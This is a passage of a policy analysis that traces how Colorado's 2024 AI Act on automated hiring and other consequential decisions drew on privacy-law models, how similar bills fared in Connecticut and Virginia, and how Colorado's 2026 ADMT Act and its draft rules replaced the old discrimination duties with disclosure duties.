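### Where the borrowing stopped

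Privacy laws usually apply only to companies that handle a lot of data. The Washington bill covered those with data on at least 100,000 consumers, or on 25,000 if they made half their revenue from selling data. Colorado's privacy law also has a 100,000-consumer threshold, and job applicants' data does not count towards it, according to guidance from the Colorado Attorney General. The employer in the example, with 400 applicants, might have fallen far outside the privacy law. The AI Act had no such threshold, and its exemption for small deployers depended mainly on the number of staff.

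That makes sense for a law about decisions, because a company can do serious harm by rejecting 240 people even if it holds data on few other people.

The bigger departure was the duty to protect people from discriminatory outcomes. Privacy law mostly governs how companies collect, use and share personal data, and a tool can discriminate even when its data are accurate and lawfully obtained. Protecting privacy can even conflict with preventing discrimination. The Washington bill would have required companies to get a person's consent before using data on their racial or ethnic origin. A company needs that data to compare pass rates between ethnic groups, and the people who consent may not be typical of applicants.

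### What Gray wrote about the Washington bill

Gray's published work on these structures dates from early 2020, when Washington's legislature was considering its privacy bill. *It's Raining Privacy Bills* (Sanderson, Ringrose and Gray, January 2020) explained the bill's split between controllers and processors, its profiling opt-out and its data protection assessments. The bill also required companies to offer consumers an internal appeal if they refused to act on a privacy request, such as a request to delete data. This appeal did not cover decisions about jobs or loans.

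The bill's section on facial recognition was closer to Colorado's later AI Act. It required vendors to let others test their systems for accuracy and fairness, and to address any unfair differences in performance that the tests revealed. It also required companies using the technology to provide meaningful human review of decisions that could deprive someone of a job or a home. The Colorado act applied a similar combination of duties to a much wider range of software, but did not require vendors to allow outside testing.

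In February 2020, Gray, Sanderson and Ringrose concluded in *Comparison of the proposed 2020 Washington Privacy Act (SSB-6281)* that the bill could be a useful model for other states and for Congress. They noted that privacy advocates had criticised California's law for leaving most of the work to consumers, and that Washington's bill would place more obligations on companies, including risk assessments.

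The fullest argument came on 25 February in Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna's *Close to the Finish Line*. Some Washington lawmakers were wondering whether a flawed bill might be worse than none, and Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna suggested that these lawmakers were holding out for a perfect bill at the expense of a good one. They argued that the bill was stronger than anything before it in the United States and that the legislature could improve it later, as California had when it amended its own law at least eight times within months.

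They also defended the option of leaving enforcement to the attorney general. European law lets individuals sue, but Europe lacks the large, contingency-based class actions common in America, and its companies had been subject to privacy rules since 1995. Fines of $7,500 per violation, multiplied by the number of people affected, could also exceed the European maximum of 4 per cent of global revenue. For a company with revenue of $1 billion, that would happen once violations affected about 5,300 people.

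The calculation covers what an attorney general could demand, but not how often the office would have the staff to bring a case. The argument about improving a law later is reasonable when companies can start to follow the law while legislators revise it. It is weaker when the central definitions are disputed, because companies then do not know what to prepare for. Gray and Zanfir-Fortuna wrote the post about privacy four years before Colorado's AI bill, so it is not evidence of Gray's view of that bill.

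Washington did not pass the bill that year. When it returned in 2021, Grant (2021) attacked its basic design in *Analysis of Concerns about the Washington Privacy Act, S. 5062*, written for the Consumer Federation of America. Grant called "notice and opt-out" outdated because it leaves people to work out what will happen to their data and then act to stop it, and wanted companies to ask for consent first.

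The objection applies to part of Colorado's AI Act. A rejected applicant had to read the statement of reasons, notice what was wrong and appeal, and many people would not have bothered. But the employer's risk programme and yearly review did not depend on complaints, so the Act relied less on consumers than the privacy bills did.

### FPF's 2021 advice

The 2021 paper on automated decisions has no byline, so its recommendations are FPF's rather than Gray's. FPF wrote it in response to a wave of state bills on automated decision-making, most of them about government use. Three of its recommendations are useful for judging what Colorado did three years later.

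It urged lawmakers to define the systems they were worried about rather than use one definition for everything. A New Jersey bill covered any computation that "facilitates human decision-making", which could include software that counts cars to decide when to close a motorway lane. FPF preferred a California bill limited to high-risk uses that materially affect a person. Colorado's Act would not have covered the traffic software, because closing a lane is not a consequential decision about a person.

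It was still hard to tell what the Act covered. Rodriguez recalled a member of the state's task force who photographed medical equipment for a website. The member's lawyer had advised that the Act applied because it mentioned health care. The lawyer was almost certainly wrong, since the photographs played no part in decisions about anyone's treatment. But the definition depended on whether an output was "capable of altering" a decision, which encouraged cautious advice. BSA (2024) proposed covering only systems specifically designed or modified to make consequential decisions. That would have been clearer, but an employer could have avoided the law by using a general-purpose chatbot to filter résumés. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Colorado's replacement law takes a middle course by requiring that the output actually affect the outcome.

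FPF also asked for clear criteria on when a change to a system requires a new assessment, because machine-learning systems may change constantly. Colorado handled this well by not treating changes from a system's continued learning as a substantial modification if the deployer had planned for them in its first assessment and the technical documentation included them. However, this meant a system could drift towards discrimination without triggering a new assessment before the next annual one.

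The second recommendation was to fit assessments and disclosures to their readers. FPF thought consumers needed short, simple ones, while regulators might need technical detail that companies should not have to publish. Colorado followed this closely, with plain-language notices for individuals, a website summary for the public and full assessments for the attorney general on request. But companies may not be frank with regulators. Stauss said that some write two assessments, one for outsiders and one protected by attorney-client privilege. The Act let companies share privileged material with the attorney general without losing the privilege. But it also excused them from any obligation that would violate an evidentiary privilege, so the attorney general might have seen only the more flattering assessment.

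FPF's third recommendation was to build on existing law. Colorado did this for insurers, treating those already subject to its 2021 law on insurance algorithms as compliant with the AI Act. It did the same for banks whose regulators had equivalent rules on high-risk AI, provided the rules required regular audits for discrimination. The Act's links to civil rights law were much vaguer. FPF's list of laws to consult similarly covered the GDPR and the California and Virginia privacy laws in detail and mentioned the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but left out the main federal laws against discrimination in employment and housing.

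## How the model fared in Connecticut, Virginia and Colorado

The model that Maroney and Rodriguez drafted is not in force in any of the three states that came closest to adopting it. Connecticut's legislature twice failed to pass it, Virginia's governor vetoed a version of it, and Colorado replaced its law before any company had to comply. Connecticut and Colorado's current laws mainly require companies to tell people about automated decisions, and neither requires companies to check whether their systems discriminate.

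### Connecticut

Connecticut's 2024 bill, SB 2, was somewhat broader than the Colorado law based on it. According to Rice's *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet*, it also covered criminal assessments and required developers to mark AI-generated content so that others could detect it. Under SB 2, Connecticut's attorney general could not have sued over conduct that the state's human rights commission was already pursuing. Colorado's law left open whether the state could bring two cases over the same discrimination.

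After Governor Lamont's veto threat stopped that bill in the House, Maroney tried again in 2025. The new SB 2 added a third role, the *integrator*, a company that builds someone else's high-risk system into its own product without substantially modifying it. A payroll company that added another firm's applicant-scoring tool to its software would have been an integrator, but under Colorado's two categories it was arguably neither a developer nor a deployer.

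*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) reports that the Connecticut Senate passed the 2025 bill only after narrowing it mainly to transparency. Lamont still threatened another veto because the bill might hamper innovation, and it collapsed.

Lamont finally signed an AI law, SB 5, on 27 May 2026. Maroney wrote this one too, according to LexBlog, but most of its 39 sections deal with other subjects, such as companion chatbots and social media. The part closest to SB 2 covers tools used in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains that this part still divides duties between developers and deployers and keeps the phrase "substantial factor". To count as one, a tool's output has to "meaningfully" alter the outcome, whereas under Colorado's 2024 law it only had to be capable of altering it.

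Since SB 5 took effect on 1 October 2026, employers announcing mass layoffs have had to tell the state's labour department whether the layoffs are related to AI. From 1 October 2027, employers will also have to notify applicants about hiring tools. The notice will have to give the tool's trade name, the purpose of the decision, the categories and sources of data, and how the tool will assess applicants.

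The law does not require bias audits or risk assessments. But using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim, and courts may consider whether a company tested for bias. FPF concludes that this strongly encourages testing. The encouragement may be weaker, because a company that finds a disparity must either fix it or explain it in court. A company that expects few lawsuits might prefer not to test.

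### Virginia and the 2025 session

Virginia's legislature passed its own bill on high-risk AI, HB 2094, in February 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March. He argued that it would discourage investment and job creation, that its rigid framework did not suit a fast-changing industry, and that it would burden small firms and start-ups without large legal departments the most. He added that existing laws protected people against discrimination and misuse of their data.

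The bill was narrower than Colorado's law. It covered only systems specifically intended to make consequential decisions autonomously or to be a substantial factor in them, and it defined a substantial factor as the principal basis for the decision. An employer whose recruiters gave real weight to other evidence could probably have avoided its requirements. The bill also excluded people acting in an employment context from its definition of a consumer, so it was unclear whether job applicants had any rights under it, even though it listed employment among its covered decisions.

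Youngkin vetoed the bill despite its many limits, so narrowing the scope was evidently not enough to satisfy opponents. They objected to the assessments and risk programmes themselves. Some also objected to the bill's resemblance to European law. According to Gluck and colleagues, civil society groups replied that the similarities were superficial and that both Virginia's bill and Colorado's law were much narrower than the EU's AI Act.

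In FPF's 2025 study, Gluck and colleagues tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. About 9 per cent became law. Other trackers counted more than 1,000 AI bills that year, but FPF left out those that merely mentioned AI, updated criminal law or dealt with areas such as elections. It sorted the remaining bills by main focus.

High-risk and automated-decision bills made up 11 per cent of the total. Nineteen of them never moved past introduction, five advanced beyond one chamber, and none created a new standalone framework. The paper concludes that lawmakers moved away from broad frameworks towards narrower rules based on disclosure.

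The bill count alone is weak evidence for this, because only about two of those 24 bills would have passed at the overall success rate of 9 per cent. Better evidence is that legislators repeatedly removed or weakened governance requirements to get bills passed, as Connecticut's Senate did, while eight of the laws and regulations adopted that year required companies to inform people about AI. Gluck and colleagues also found that legislators kept using Colorado's terms even as they dropped its requirements. Utah and Montana, for example, enacted laws that used its concepts of high-risk systems or consequential decisions for much more limited purposes.

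The study compares the new disclosure rules to the "notice and choice" approach in privacy law, which advocates have long criticised for leaving consumers to protect their own privacy. It leaves open whether the AI rules will have the same weakness.

### Two years of revision in Colorado

In June 2024, shortly after Colorado enacted its law, state leaders Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised in a joint letter to revise it before it took effect, focusing more on the companies that develop AI and less on smaller ones that use it. Rodriguez introduced a revision, SB 25-318, about a week before the end of the 2025 session, but negotiations failed and the bill died. In a special session that August, the legislature postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026. Opponents were arguing that the law would stifle innovation and drive companies out of the state, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Colorado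 Presses Pause on Its AI Act* (2025).

Polis then convened a policy group, which published a proposal to reduce the burden on businesses while still protecting consumers. Rice (2026) writes in *SB 189* that Rodriguez put most of this proposal into a new bill a few weeks later.

By then the federal government was also putting pressure on Colorado. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), President Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled out the state's AI law and told the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's law, claiming that it violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark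 AI Law* (2026).

Weiser said he would not enforce the old law while its replacement was pending. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April during the litigation. Such an order does not settle whether a law is constitutional.

Rodriguez's new bill, SB 26-189, appeared on 1 May. Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* records that it passed on 12 May and that Polis signed it on 14 May. The legislature considered it for 11 days, compared with 28 days for the original law, although the policy group had already done much of the work.

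### What the new law changed

SB 26-189, known as the ADMT Act, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It removes the duties to prevent and report discrimination but keeps most of the individual rights in some form. It also adds rules on who pays when a system discriminates.

| Duty or rule | Colorado AI Act | ADMT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No |
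| Risk programme, impact assessment and yearly review | Yes, except for small deployers | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Vendor's information for deployers | Included tests and safeguards against bias | Uses, training data, known limitations and instructions |
| Notice before a decision | Purpose and description of the system | That a system is in use, and how to learn more |
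| Explanation of a refusal | Principal reasons | The system's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Fault in discrimination cases | No rule | Divided between vendor and deployer |
| Contracts that shift liability for a company's own discrimination | No rule | Void, with an exception for misused tools |

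Under the new law, the employer in the earlier hiring example would have to tell each rejected applicant within 30 days what part the tool played. If the applicant asked, the employer would have to name the tool and its developer and describe the data used. It would not have to look for or report the gap between the two ethnic groups' pass rates.

The change in the standard for human review could matter a great deal, because the employer can now argue that reviewing the 240 rejected résumés would cost too much. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 40 hours, or less if some applicants did not request a review. But Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* also defines a proper review more strictly than the old law did. The reviewer must be trained, consider the primary evidence, have authority to change the decision, and not simply defer to the system.

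Colorado also dropped the small-deployer exemption, so an employer with 40 staff has the same duties as one with 60. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* counts this universal coverage as a strength, since privacy laws often exempt smaller companies.

The new law narrows the scope by requiring that a system process personal data and actually affect the outcome, but broadens it by requiring only that a decision "relate to" a covered field. Because the law excludes advertising, it does not cover a social media platform's choice of who sees a job advertisement, which resolves one of Dean Ball's two puzzles. It probably still covers a business owner who filters résumés with ChatGPT, because the exclusion for general-purpose chatbots does not apply if someone intends to use the chatbot for a consequential decision.

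The signed text omits legal services, although FPF's post describes the covered fields as the same as before. The post also describes employment coverage as limited to hiring. By July, in its comments to the attorney general, the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) was less certain, noting that a tool for choosing whom to dismiss arguably "relates to" the terms of employment. The text gives some support to that broader reading because it counts employees as consumers and lists a decision that "terminates" an opportunity as an adverse outcome.

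If a rejected applicant sues under state discrimination law, a court must divide fault between the vendor and the employer. The vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool as the vendor intended, documented or marketed it. FPF summarises the ban on indemnity clauses as stopping deployers from shifting liability to developers, but the text also generally stops developers from making deployers pay for the developers' own discrimination, unless the deployers misused the tool.

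FPF argues that disclosure will help people bring such cases. Knowing a tool's name might help applicants to different employers discover that the same product rejected them. But they would not receive the pass rates. The new system no longer requires anyone to calculate these rates, even though it relies on lawsuits to uncover discrimination and the rates would have made it easiest to prove.

The state has not planned for much enforcement either. The law gives Weiser's department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that it needs four-tenths of a full-time employee. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed and was not knowing or repeated, the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before suing.

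### Why the old law fell

Neither side's explanation for the old law's defeat is fully convincing. Its sponsor blamed "massive amounts of money," while business groups said that the law was unworkable and that small companies could not afford to comply.

Lobbying may well have mattered, but the law also had critics with other motives. Polis had doubts on the day he signed it, and Weiser, who would have had to enforce it, thought it put too much of the burden on deployers. The claim that the law was unworkable was never tested, because no company ever had to comply. The complaint about small businesses is only partly fair. The old law excused most deployers with fewer than 50 staff from its costliest duties. Start-ups that sold AI tools had a better case, because the law gave them no such relief.

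FPF adds that Colorado had become an outlier after other states failed to pass similar laws. This seems important because a company can more easily justify the cost of impact assessments if several states require them, and the lawmakers' group had hoped for that kind of coordination. Skadden thinks the replacement was probably a response to federal pressure. That may explain why the bill moved quickly in May 2026, but Colorado's leaders had promised revisions 18 months before Trump's order.

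FPF also sees a choice between detailed rules and vague duties. Large, cautious companies may prefer detailed rules because following them offers protection in court. A start-up may prefer vague duties and a small risk of a lawsuit because it would rather spend its money on growth. On this view, the new law favours start-ups. It is less obviously good for applicants, who are harmed if a company takes the risk and its tool discriminates.

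### The lawsuit and the draft rules

xAI's case was still going on in early October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. EPIC thinks that the new law may make some or all of the claims moot. The equal protection claim looks especially weak now that the discrimination duties have gone. A First Amendment challenge might survive in another form, since the new law still requires companies to make disclosures.

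Weiser must adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027. He published a first draft on 11 August and a revised one on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. He does not appear to have adopted final rules by late November.

In comments that Rice, Justine Gluck and Daniel Hales signed in July, FPF urged Weiser to bring the new law closer to the Colorado Privacy Act. Some of its suggestions would help applicants. For example, FPF proposed reading a vendor's duty to disclose "known risks" as including the results of tests for disparate impact, which would restore part of what the legislature removed.

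FPF also asked Weiser to consider borrowing California's threshold, which covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. This would help employers, who could avoid the law by having a recruiter properly consider each score. The threshold is also hard to reconcile with Colorado's statute, which covers outputs that affect a decision by ranking or scoring people.

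FPF also argued that having both a right to opt out beforehand and a right to appeal afterwards would be redundant, and cited California's rule that a company may offer either. But the privacy act's opt-out does not cover job applicants in Colorado, so they have only the right to appeal.

The draft rules go further than the statute's wording in several places. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the August version required employers to give the principal reasons for a refusal and did not accept generic references to "internal policies". The old law also required principal reasons, but the new statute mentions only a description of the decision and the system's role in it.

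The US Chamber of Commerce objected to much of the October draft. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that one of its presumptions confuses correlation with causation and penalises accurate tools. If a recruiter looks at a tool's output about an applicant and the decision matches it, the draft presumes that the tool materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this, for instance by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information.

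Agreement between a tool and a recruiter is poor evidence that the tool influenced the recruiter. If each rejected 60 per cent of applicants at random, they would agree 52 per cent of the time. But unlike an applicant, the employer can find out how the recruiter reached a decision, so it is reasonable to make the employer produce evidence of this, provided that ordinary notes are enough.

Crenshaw also opposed a requirement to name sources of personal data, including data brokers, schools and former employers, and wanted companies to disclose only categories of sources. The statute requires "types, categories, and sources of personal data", which fits Weiser's reading better, and an applicant can hardly correct an error at an unnamed data broker. The Chamber's objection to the presumption that an employer knows where its vendor got the data is stronger, because the statute requires this information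 only to the extent that the employer receives it from the vendor.

Crenshaw wrote that human review under the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. That leaves out the requirements to consider primary evidence and not to default to the tool.

The Chamber wanted the duties under the rules to start at least twelve months after the rules were final. Weiser had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Other technology and banking groups also complained about the timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Their complaint is fair, since companies may see the final text only weeks before they must follow it. Publishing the rules with a short, fixed grace period would give companies more certainty than a promise of restrained enforcement.

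EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the draft a positive step but warned that deployers could use some of its provisions to evade their responsibilities. EPIC's Kara Williams repeated the warning at the hearing.

### California's rules

California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. Because they are part of its privacy law, they cover only businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, hold data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or make more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, contrasts this with Colorado, where the law covers organisations of any size, including non-profits.

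California gives people more protection once its rules apply. A company must explain beforehand how the system works and what will happen to those who opt out. It must then offer either the opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An exception covers tools used solely to assess whether someone can do a job, but only if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate.

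The employer in the hiring example might be too small for these rules to apply, and could avoid them anyway by having its recruiters make the decisions. A larger California employer that let the tool decide would have good reason to compare pass rates between ethnic groups, because it could lose the exception if the tool discriminated. Colorado's new law offers no comparable reward for checking.
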